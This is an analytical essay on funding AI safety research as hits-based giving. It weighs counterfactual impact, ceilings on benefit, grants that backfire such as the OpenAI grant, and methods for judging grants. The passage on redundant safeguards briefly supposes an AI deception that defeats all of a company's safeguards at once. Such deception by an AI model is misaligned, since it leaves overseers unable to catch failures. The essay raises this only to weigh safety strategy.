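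Several replies questioned whether the early entrants had been skilled or lucky. One person knew of about a dozen people who had been at the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now worked full-time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. They had probably got the idea from one another. Another reply noted that people who took AI risk seriously early also tended to take COVID-19 seriously in February 2020. Two correct calls are better evidence of skill than one, but someone who was pessimistic about everything would have made both. A further reply argued that much of the early work now looks overconfident and is probably wrong, which would leave less success to explain.

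Ngo still found that his most insightful conversations were often with people who had been there from the beginning, but he offered explanations that don't require the founders to be more talented. They may have developed their ideas during a period of early blogging that nobody can now repeat. They may also seem brilliant because they are the most fluent in a way of thinking that they invented. Ngo added that he might just be pessimistic.

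Others accepted the heavy tail but not his conclusion about recruiting. One person ran about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and judged how well at least half of them understood the core ideas of alignment. Only two met the standard. Although this result could support seeking out the best people, the organizer thought that finding them was expensive and error-prone, and that spreading the ideas widely was a cheap way to reach good people whom nobody had spotted. The standard was also one person's own, and it measured understanding of accepted ideas rather than the ability to produce new ones.

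Another reply defended having many researchers. If one researcher produces 32 times as much as a typical one, a hundred typical researchers still produce about three times as much as that person, provided their work adds up. It does for some tasks, such as testing models for many kinds of bad behaviour, but it may not for a conceptual breakthrough, because a hundred partial ideas might never amount to the one needed. The reply suggested that many people could do the more easily checked research now, which would make it safer to use later AI models for the harder conceptual work.

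In a separate comment, Ngo wrote that funders struggle, even in hindsight, to tell which safety research was good. This is hard to reconcile with confidence about who the best researchers are. He might answer that a few insiders can tell even though funders can't, but funders would then need to know which insiders to believe.

### How soon would others have found it?

The delay before a replacement can only be a guess, but for some lines of alignment work there are clues.

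RLHF is probably the most successful method to come out of alignment research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems to play games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. The 2022 OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations applied the approach to language models, and it became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. But other researchers had been training simpler systems from human feedback for years before 2017, and every company with a language model badly wanted one that followed instructions. Someone else would probably have developed RLHF within one to three years. A couple of years can matter a lot in such a fast-moving field, but the citations make the contribution look far less replaceable than it was. Whether having RLHF earlier reduced the risk at all is disputed, because it also made AI products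 more useful.

Mechanistic interpretability looks harder to replace, at least at the start. Chris Olah and colleagues published an influential series of articles in 2020 that traced small circuits inside image-recognition networks. Anyone could read them and continue the work, yet few people did at first. The paper counts from the 2026 dataset are about 34 for 2020, 69 for 2021, 81 for 2022 and 125 for 2023. If the idea had been about to occur to many others, you would expect a faster response. (Slow growth could also mean that most people were waiting for language models worth studying, so this is only suggestive.)

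By the autumn of 2023 the direction was much more crowded. Two groups, one at Anthropic and one made up mostly of researchers outside the large companies, published very similar results about three weeks apart. Both had used sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people could interpret. If either group had given up, the world would have had the main result almost as soon. Both papers became well known, but each group's counterfactual impact must have been much smaller than its success suggests. Starting a direction can therefore have a large counterfactual impact even when many of the famous projects within it don't, and a funder who arrives once the direction is popular may be paying for work that others would soon have done anyway.

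The founding of AI safety as a field may be the best case for Pace's view. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, published an essay in 1993 about surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had read Vinge as a teenager, turned to safety only around 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Someone replying to Ngo asked why nobody with an established career had stepped in sooner, as established researchers had in cryptography and game theory. Ngo didn't think the seven years between Vinge's essay and Yudkowsky's turn to safety were a long gap. But almost nobody acted on the idea in that time, even though it was public, which suggests that a replacement for the founders might have taken years more to appear. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 would surely have drawn attention to the problem anyway,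 which limits how long the delay could have been.

Even this long delay is weak evidence that the founders had rare ability. The person who asked the question had worried about an AI takeover since reading one of Vinge's novels in 1994, but went into cryptography because they expected plenty of smarter people to work on AI safety.

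## How limits on benefit and the risk of harm change the argument

A venture investor can hope for almost unlimited gains and can lose no more than they invest. Grants for safety research, by contrast, can't remove more risk than exists, and they can add to it. A brilliant project may also achieve nothing if another necessary part of the safety effort is missing.

### How much a ceiling matters

If AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, even a perfect solution can lower that chance by only 15 percentage points. This limit cuts off the top of the tail of possible benefits, which seems to weaken the case for seeking hits. How much it weakens the case depends on how far the limit is above the benefit of an ordinary useful project.

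For a power law with a minimum payoff of 1 and a highest possible payoff of M, the average is

(α−1)/(α−2) · (1 − M^(−(α−2))) / (1 − M^(−(α−1)))

| Highest possible payoff | Average at α = 2.3 | Average at α = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 59 |
| No limit | 4.3 | infinite |

At α = 2.3, a ceiling of 1,000 lowers the average by only about an eighth, while a ceiling of 10 nearly halves it. (The formula assumes that payoffs above M never occur. If projects that would have passed the ceiling earned exactly M instead, the averages would be 3.9 and 2.7.)

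The ceiling matters much more if α is below 2, because the rarest outcomes then account for most of the average. At α = 1.8, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million makes the average about five times as large. A funder who thinks the tail is that heavy can't calculate an expected value without knowing how much risk there is to remove.

Estimates of that risk are guesses, but they give a sense of scale. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. If a small but useful project removes a thousandth of a percentage point of risk, the most any project could remove, 15 points, is 15,000 times as much, so the limit hardly affects the argument. For a whole research programme that removes 3 points, the limit is only five times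 as much. The limit is therefore a weak objection to seeking hits among ordinary grants, but a stronger one when a funder is comparing entire fields.

A large success also reduces the benefit of later ones. Suppose two projects can each remove 60% of whatever risk remains. The first removes 60% of the original risk and the second removes 24%, although it is just as effective.

Returns also diminish as a field grows. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers, starting from one, cuts the remaining risk by 10%. A field of 1,024 researchers will have removed 65% of the original risk, an average of 0.064% each, but the next researcher will remove only about 0.005%, less than a tenth of the average. A funder who uses the average to value a new grant would therefore be far too optimistic.

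The average record of a mature field is a poor estimate of what more money would do there, though newcomers don't always contribute less than the people before them. A hundred people in one organisation may manage something that a hundred scattered researchers can't, and somebody who opens a new direction isn't just adding to a crowded one.

### When the weakest part decides

Startups mostly succeed or fail separately, so an investor can add up their returns. The benefits of safety projects may not add up this way. Suppose safety requires a training method that works, tests that reveal when it hasn't worked, security that stops thieves from copying the model, and rules that make companies use all of this. If the first three each have a 90% chance of being good enough, the rules have a 10% chance, and the chances are independent, the whole effort has a 7.3% chance of success.

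A breakthrough that raises the chance that the training method works from 90% to 99% adds only 0.7 percentage points to the total. Modest progress that raises the chance of adequate rules from 10% to 20% adds 7.3 points, ten times as much. If the chance of adequate rules were already 90%, the same training breakthrough would add 6.6 points, so its value depends mainly on the work of other people, who may not know about it.

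The most valuable project then supplies what is missing, even if it is dull and the people doing it are merely competent. Payoffs can still be very unequal, but a researcher's brilliance or past success predicts them less well. A funder needs to know the state of the whole effort as well as the merits of each applicant.

Judging grants one at a time can also undervalue them when two parts are missing. Suppose two of the four parts each have a 90% chance of success and the other two each have a 10% chance. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8%. Raising one weak part to 90% increases that to 7.3%, but raising both increases it to 66%. A funder who assessed either grant alone would count only about a tenth of the gain from making both.

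*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, the other 0.1% are more informative. At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would fail a thousand times a day, and a malicious user would look for those failures. A project that raises the average score without fixing the dangerous cases may have little safety value.

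The case for a single decisive breakthrough is still reasonable. A method that reliably made AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended would make monitoring less important, and the resulting systems could help with security and further research. Safeguards might also be backups for each other, rather than all being necessary. If disaster happens only when all three of a company's safeguards fail, one perfect safeguard is enough to prevent it, and three that each fail 20% of the time independently leave a 0.8% chance of disaster.

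But safeguards may fail together. If the same deception defeats all three, the chance of disaster is still 20%, and a fourth safeguard of the same type would not lower it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines possible shared failures among influential training and design methods. It sets aside monitoring, testing with deliberate attacks and governance, but considers them promising additional layers because they work so differently. The risk of shared failure is a reason to value an unusual safeguard above a slightly better version of a familiar one.

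Experience so far fits the idea of many necessary parts fairly well. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy staff member, writes that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. Examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, companies' safety policies and some technical research. lukeprog adds that writings about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, so a few early works may have mattered enormously, even though it took many other people to put them into practice.

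### Grants that backfire

Karnofsky's hypothetical risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so it would prevent 500 on average. If the project also had a 2% chance of backfiring and causing 30,000 deaths, it would cause 600 deaths on average through that risk. The grant would then cause a net 100 deaths on average, even though it would be five times as likely to succeed as to backfire.

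A funder could make many such grants without noticing that they were a bad idea, because its record could still look excellent. In 20 grants, it would expect two successes and have a 67% chance of seeing no disaster.

The case for hits-based funding is weaker if harms also have a heavy tail. One commenter on the debate between Pace and Ngo illustrated this possibility with revolutions. Suppose gains and harms have the same minimum size, but the power-law exponent α is 2.3 for gains and 2.1 for harms. The average gain is then 4.3 times the minimum and the average harm is 11 times the minimum, so harms outweigh gains even if they happen only 40% as often.

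When the initial risk of catastrophe is low, a project has less room to reduce it than to increase it. If the risk is 15%, a project can lower it by at most 15 percentage points but could in principle raise it by 85. Very few projects could have effects that large, but a funder who thinks a grant might have an extraordinary effect on AI should consider that it could increase the risk as well as reduce it.

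Even successful alignment research can cause harm. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment work may therefore increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of this danger. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to commit a crime could also stop it from discussing a massacre, and *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship.

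Neither paper recommends abandoning alignment research. The second paper cites suicides that reports have linked to poorly aligned chatbots and argues that alignment becomes more important as AI systems act with less supervision. Refusing a grant also has consequences, so a funder has to compare the harm a project might do with the harm it might prevent.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a hard case because the funder was trying to reduce a danger by supporting an organisation that might create it. Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with one of the few groups that employed top researchers and were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best.

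The board seat was central to the plan. Open Philanthropy wrote that Karnofsky would visit OpenAI about once a week and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He expected to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. Open Philanthropy saw this difference as a reason for the partnership, since the two sides might learn from each other.

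Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", but its published reasoning did not discuss whether the grant might speed up dangerous AI. This is a serious omission because OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's staff may have discussed the risk privately. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, which may have made the risk harder to include.

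Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's overall effect, which he called highly debatable, from the effect of a grant that gave Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

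Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year, nearly a third of the roughly $32 million it spent in 2017, though the money alone probably didn't decide OpenAI's future. Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, and that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money elsewhere or become a for-profit company sooner. This matters because extra money has less effect on a lab that already has plenty. Suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A lab that can afford 100 experiments has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and thirty more experiments raise that to 73%. Thirty more would barely change the chance for a lab that can already afford 1,000.

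Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI may have mattered more than its money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman argued in 2017 that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have benefited from being approved by Open Philanthropy as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. People worried about AI could reasonably have taken a grant of that size as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work, and some of them would have helped make its models more capable.

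Critics and defenders also disagree about how to weigh faster AI development against safety. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a discussion from July 2023, one participant argued that speeding up the AI race by 0.001% would be an excellent trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Nick Laing replied that a speed-up of 0.1% might well do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could reverse this conclusion. Over ten years, a speed-up of 0.001% is less than an hour, and 0.1% is less than four days. Another comment included a guess that people with altruistic motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by between six months and three years, though the grant was not responsible for most of them being there.

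A rough calculation shows how easily the grant's net effect can change from good to bad. Suppose those employees brought powerful AI forward by 18 months and the grant was responsible for 1% of that, or about five and a half days. If each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing those days raises it by 0.015 points. Suppose also that the board seat had a 1% chance of lowering the risk by two points, an average reduction of 0.02 points. The grant then lowers the risk slightly overall, but it would raise the risk if it were responsible for 2% of the speed-up. Nobody knows any of these numbers to within a factor of two, and probably not to within a factor of ten.

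Knowing what happened on the board might narrow the range, but little of it is public. People close to Open Philanthropy say Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review it planned for the end of the grant.

In November 2023, two years after Karnofsky left, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was one of the directors who voted to remove him. Altman returned within days, and Toner and most of the others who had voted against him lost their seats. Critics took this as proof that the board had little real power. Defenders pointed out that for a few days Altman's removal looked as though it might last, so the outcome was not obvious in 2017.

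Those events show a weakness in the original bet. A board seat gives influence only while it is held and the board has power, whereas any speed-up is permanent. Still, Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, joined the OpenAI board in September 2026. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. His decision supports the idea that a seat can be worth having, but his assessment is disappointing for anyone who hoped that early influence would make OpenAI safe.

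The grant's effect could have been good or bad, and the public evidence doesn't show which. It is clearer that Open Philanthropy accounted poorly for the risk of harm, because it explained why the possible benefits were large but gave outsiders no comparable estimate of what could go wrong.

### Safety work that advances AI

A funder can avoid AI companies and still speed up AI, because some alignment research, notably RLHF, also makes models easier to sell.

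Christiano argues that developing RLHF was worthwhile because researchers need basic solutions before they can study harder problems, and because several more ambitious alignment methods use the same technical ingredients. He also thinks that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that avoiding it would have hidden what models could do, making progress come later and more suddenly. He has guessed that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

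Critics think Christiano greatly underestimates the commercial effect of RLHF. One attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared the resulting race between companies to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano answered that the chat format and free public access mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well.

Replaceability can't settle this dispute by itself. If another group would have developed RLHF a year later, the original researchers caused only a year's worth of harm and benefit, so a defender who discounts the harm for this reason has to discount the benefit too. The dispute then depends on whether the extra year was worth more to people studying safety or to people building more powerful models.

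In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture makes the opposing case that progress grows exponentially, so a small early step can bring catastrophe significantly closer. This is only partly right. If capabilities double every year, a single improvement of 1% brings any later milestone forward by about five days, whether the improvement comes early or late. The effect compounds only if the improvement raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investment. A growth rate 1% higher for ten years brings a milestone forward by more than a month. The critics therefore have a stronger case for worrying about ChatGPT than about a minor technical trick.

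Conjecture also points out that one group can advance AI without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. People can also gain money and prestige by finding reasons to build more capable systems, so Conjecture wants overwhelming evidence before anyone builds them for the sake of safety. That standard seems too strict for research with a minor side effect on capabilities, since almost no practical alignment work could meet it. It is more reasonable for a project whose main product is a more powerful model.

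### Guarding against harm

Karnofsky's test of imagining a grant's worst plausible case as well as its best is a sensible start, but people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any AI project, so a funder also has to estimate how likely the harm is and whether it would have happened without the grant.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a numerical screen for a fund that supports alignment research. The screen uses a method from Ren and colleagues' work on "safetywashing", the practice of presenting ordinary AI progress as safety progress. Researchers score many models on many benchmarks and extract a single measure of general capability. They then check how strongly the results of the proposed safety work correlate with that measure. The fund would pay only for projects whose correlation falls below a chosen limit.

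The screen could catch projects that relabel capability research, but it has serious gaps. A high correlation may only mean that better models do well on the safety test anyway, which would make the project unnecessary rather than dangerous. A low correlation doesn't rule out other harms, such as censorship. And a theoretical proposal may have no benchmark results to check.

People who object to a grant can notice dangers that a formula leaves out. The grant in the earlier example causes 100 deaths on average. If outside critics stop half of the projects that would backfire and, by mistake, a tenth of those that would succeed, the average benefit falls from 500 deaths prevented to 450, and the average harm falls from 600 deaths to 300. Each proposal then prevents 150 deaths on average. Losing some hits is well worth it here because the critics stop a much larger share of the disasters than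 of the hits.

The critics need to be independent, and the funder has to take them seriously. Before its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy consulted AI labs and other safety organisations, but its named technical advisers included two OpenAI researchers, and it didn't publish what objections anyone had raised. Funders who have turned a project down are a useful source of criticism, because a funder who says yes after others have declined may have missed a problem they saw.

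A funder can also start with steps it can undo. It can pay in stages, as venture firms do, or give a few trusted researchers access to a result before deciding whether to publish it. This works only if harm appears early and stops when the funding stops. Open Philanthropy could decline to renew its grant to OpenAI after three years, but it could not take back its endorsement or any progress the money had paid for.

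## Judging safety grants without exits or valuations

A venture fund can measure its success by adding up what its companies returned, but a grantmaker needs another measure. It can ask a reviewer how its grants went, count the people its projects reached, or look at later funding, use by AI companies, and forecasts. Any of these might separate good grants from bad ones, but most can't show how much better the best grants were than the rest, which is needed to test the case for hits-based giving.

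### Better or worse than expected

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes fairly small grants, many of them to individuals who work on AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere graded 23 of its grants from two funding rounds, about two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
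| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere mostly relied on a quick search of Google and two online forums. The six grants with very little information had received 36% of the money. They may not have failed, because when Sempere followed up on some of the quiet grantees, a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

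The grades mainly reflect visible success. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected. But Sempere added that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain.

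Even a perfect version of this table would show nothing about the tail. If one of the six best grants did a thousand times as much good as the other five, it would still count as just one grant that did better than expected.

The proportion of successes doesn't help either, because it depends on what the fund expected. If payoffs follow a power law with an α of 2.3 and the fund expected each grant to achieve the average, only about 15% of grants, or three or four out of 23, would beat expectations. If it expected the median result, about half would. If payoffs follow a bell curve, about half would beat expectations in either case. Six grants actually did, which is compatible with a heavy tail, a thin tail or badly set expectations. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The same rate could also come from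 a fund that took too little risk or chose badly.

Missing verdicts are a bigger problem when a few grants do most of the good. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Including the six that left little information, 11 of the 28 grants have no verdict. If one grant did most of the good, and each was equally likely to be that one, there is a 39% chance that it has no verdict.

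### Valuing only the innovations that spread

Missing data matter less if a few well-measured successes can pay for everything else. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), which the American aid agency USAID started in 2010, made grants for new ways to help people in poor countries, with larger grants for ideas that had stronger evidence. Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who co-founded the programme, evaluated its early grants with Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas. Their abstract, which appears in NYU Abu Dhabi Institute's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), describes a method that compares the benefits of a few innovations that spread widely with the cost of the whole portfolio:

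lower bound = Σ(s · N · b) / C

The sum covers only the innovations they could value. N is the number of people an innovation reached, b is the net benefit per person, and s is the programme's share of the money spent developing the innovation. C is the total cost of all grants in the portfolio, including administration.

The programme backed 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine of them reached more than a million people, and five of those had good enough data to estimate their value.

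*Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer 2023) works through two of the five. DIV had put $430,000 into affordable reading glasses. In a trial, glasses made tea pickers 22% more productive, and the economists assumed half that gain to be cautious. The project distributed 6.8 million pairs. DIV had supplied 5% of the development money, and its share of the benefits came to $31.8 million. DIV had also put $207,000 into road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses, which cut accidents by 25% in a trial and spread to more than 40,000 vehicles. Its 28% share of those benefits came to $2.6 million.

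The five innovations together produced $281 million in credited benefits, so the other three must account for 88% of that. These were water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and a system for monitoring attendance. The whole portfolio cost about $16 million, so it returned at least $17 per dollar even if the other 36 innovations achieved nothing. Duflo and Kremer (2023) point out that a few "superstar" innovations account for most of the benefits, much as in venture capital.

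This is better evidence for hits-based giving than Karnofsky's historical cases, because the economists started from every grant the programme made in a fixed period and counted the cost of the failures against the successes. It covers only one programme, though, and the estimate has changed a lot. USAID's *DIVidends* gives a ratio of just over 5 to 1, from a 2019 version of the paper. The Center for Global Development attributes the later increase to updated estimates of impact and a wider range of benefits. A lower bound should rise as successful innovations reach more people, but choosing to count more kinds of benefit can also raise it without any change in the world.

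The published figures aren't entirely consistent. In USAID's *A Decade of Turning Bright Ideas into Global Solutions* (2021), Kremer's letter gives the benefits of the five innovations as $281 million, while a later page gives them as $154 million. Both passages report a return of 17 to 1, but the smaller figure divided by a cost of $16 million would give less than 10 to 1.

The programme closed when the American government dismantled USAID, and its former leaders relaunched it as a charity, the DIV Fund. In *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026), the fund claims a return of $39 per dollar. It calls this an updated estimate on its website but shows no calculation beside it, so the earlier estimate of $17 deserves more weight for now.

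All these estimates come from people with a stake in the result. Kremer disclosed that he was the programme's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. Gallant ran the programme at USAID (Cheney, 2023, *How USAID's Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M*) and is now chief executive of the new fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave money to the old programme and supports the new fund. The economists' assumptions look cautious where they are visible, but an independent estimate would be more convincing.

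### Who gets the credit?

Kremer notes that dividing credit by share of investment prevents two funders from counting the same benefit twice, but doesn't show what would have happened without the grant. DIV took 5% of the credit for the glasses. The grant's counterfactual impact was 20 times the credited benefit if the project would have collapsed without DIV's $430,000, but close to zero if another donor would have paid. So although the $17 is a lower bound on credited benefits, the counterfactual impact could be lower.

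The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same approach to another fund and shows how much the division of credit matters. Five of the fund's 38 early innovations returned at least $5 for every dollar spent on all 38. The largest total benefit, $710 million, came from One Acre Fund, which serves small farmers, but the Global Innovation Fund claimed only $71 million of that. It claimed $343 million of the $526 million from Development Media International, which broadcasts radio messages about family planning. If it had claimed only a tenth of the radio project's benefits, as it did with One Acre Fund, its total credited benefits before discounting would have fallen from $582 million to about $292 million. The fund acknowledges that there is no single correct way to allocate credit.

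The method values the remaining innovations at zero, which is cautious only if they did no serious harm. That's a reasonable assumption for reading glasses and solar lamps, but it would have to be reconsidered for AI safety. One grant that sped up dangerous AI could outweigh several successes, and counting it as zero would make the portfolio look better than it was.

The formula also needs substitutes for people reached and benefit per person. Reach is the easier of the two, since a training method reaches everyone who uses a model trained with it. To measure the benefit, a laboratory could train one model with the method and one without, and count how often each misbehaves. Suppose the method prevents one harmful answer per million conversations, and people have ten billion conversations with the model in a year. The method would then prevent 10,000 harmful answers that year, and an economist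 could put a value on preventing them.

But most funders of alignment research want to prevent a catastrophe, and everyday failures may be a poor guide to how likely one is. The laboratory comparison could give a lower bound on the ordinary benefits of alignment research, but it would leave out the reduction in catastrophic risk that was supposed to make the work a hit.

### The Timaeus calculation

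Some funders instead use the money a grantee later raises from others as a substitute for a valuation. Manifund, a charity that gives individuals budgets to make grants, does this for Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Manifund (2026) counts $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, including about $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

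Manifund estimates what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, to be conservative. That is $32 million, or 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, Manifund's own $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent in total on this kind of grant.

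| Credit to Timaeus | Share of the $160 million | Multiple | Manifund's $143,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 million | 27x | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53x | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 133x | $19 million |

Manifund's conclusion that this one project was worth the cost of the whole programme holds only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit, and nobody can measure that share to within a few percentage points.

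As Manifund states, the multiple also assumes that all donations in a year form a single funding round and that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself each year. If a startup sells a fifth of its shares for $599,700, its implied value is about $3 million. If it later sells a fifth for $32 million, its implied value is $160 million, or 53 times as much. If it instead sold two-fifths for $32 million, its implied value would be $80 million and the multiple would be 27x.

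Even with constant fractions, the early donors would have made less than 53x, because Timaeus also raised money in 2024 and 2025. If it had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three years after 2023, the early donors would have kept just over half of their original stake and made about 27x with 20% credit. Manifund's share would have been worth $3.9 million, less than the cost of its programme.

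A more basic problem is that a grant is a cost. A startup investor pays for a share of future profits, so a high price is a sign that someone expects the company to earn more than it spends. Coefficient Giving's $160 million buys researchers' time and computing power, and the world benefits only if their work turns out well. If another group could do the same work for $10 million, that group would be the better investment, but Manifund's method would give its early donors a sixteenth of the return.

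The method also favours tiny early grants. Manifund's list of its best results includes a $7,200 grant that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Dividing that sum by the grant gives about 280x, five times the multiple for Timaeus, mainly because the grant was so small.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is more like a startup because part of it is now a company that can sell shares. Manifund estimates a return of about 10x on its early grants to Apollo, based on a guess that the company raised around $20 million in 2026. Investors in such a company set a price for a share of its profits, but a safety company can do a lot of good without earning much.

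### Confirmation or imitation

Follow-on funding would still be useful if it showed that well-informed people had examined the work and liked it. How much it shows depends on whether they judged independently. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each funder judges a project correctly 70% of the time. A project that one funder approves has a 70% chance of being good. The chance rises to 84% if two funders approve independently, and to 93% if three do. If the later funders simply follow the first, it stays at 70% however many join.

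Timaeus's funders weren't fully independent of one another. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that the public early grant let other funders see who was backing the work, and he was "pretty sure" it played a significant role in securing later funding. Manifund counts that later funding as a return on its grant, but some of it may have come from Manifund's own endorsement, which makes it weaker evidence that the research was good.

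Manifund's reviewer, Richardson, thought in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the grant had helped Timaeus start several months sooner, and that Timaeus would probably, though not certainly, have found the later money anyway. That is a much smaller impact than turning $143,000 into $7.6 million, but a few extra months of research by a promising group could still be an excellent use of the grant.

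There are other signs that the research went well. Timaeus has published many papers, and Richardson believed that its central idea, that networks go through important sudden changes as they train, had held up. But Richardson also admitted to understanding the research only shallowly. To learn whether the money was well spent, a funder should probably ask several people who understand the papers and had no part in funding them.

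Follow-on funding could be tested more fairly. A funder could record which applicants it only just accepted and only just rejected, keep its decisions secret from other funders for a while, and have outside researchers grade the resulting work without knowing who funded it. If the projects that later attracted the most money also got the best grades, follow-on funding would be some evidence of quality. Secrecy would delay publicity for grantees, though, and Hoogland's account suggests that publicity was one of the most useful things Manifund gave Timaeus.

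### Paying for results afterwards

Manifund would like to go further and create a market in impact certificates, which are tradeable claims to the credit for a project's good effects. An investor funds the work by buying a certificate early, and hopes to sell it later to a philanthropist who rewards successful projects. Manifund imagines that its grantmakers could have sold their share of Timaeus at the merger and used the money to fund more new projects.

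Suppose a philanthropist promises $1 million for any project that a panel judges to be a hit five years from now. An investor who sees a 10% chance of success and wants a return of 15% a year would pay about $50,000 for the certificate today. The promise must also be credible, because if the investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the philanthropist will keep it, the price falls to $25,000.

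Retroactive funding has an advantage because finished projects are easier to judge than proposals. It also directs money to investors with good judgement, who can use their winnings to fund more projects. But a panel still has to decide what the finished work was worth. Until then, the market price is a forecast of the panel's decision, and if the panel rewards famous papers, investors will fund projects likely to produce them. The panel also can't wait too long to decide. Karnofsky expected hits to take five to twenty years, and at a discount rate of 15% a year, a promise of $1 million in twenty years is worth only about $61,000 today, even if success is certain.

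Harmful projects are a worse problem. A certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so an investor gains if a project succeeds and loses only the purchase price if it causes a disaster. The earlier hypothetical grant would cause a net 100 deaths on average, yet its certificate could still sell for a high price. A philanthropist could refuse to reward any project that had looked too dangerous at the start, even if it turned out well. The panel would then need to judge past risks as well as present benefits, which is much harder.

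### Use by AI developers

An AI company's use of a safety tool is stronger evidence of its value than a citation, because the company's engineers have spent time on the tool and found it worth keeping. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use interpretability tools from Neuronpedia, which got its first funding, $2,500, through Manifund in 2023.

AI developers don't always reveal which tools they use. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* looked into Transluce, a research lab that makes tools for examining AI behaviour. Anthropic mentioned Transluce's tool Docent in the safety report for Claude 4, but no later report on a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools, although Transluce says many people use Docent. FutureSearch notes that companies are more likely to name the organisations that test their models than the software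 they use to read the results. Counting public mentions would therefore undervalue useful software compared with outside testing.

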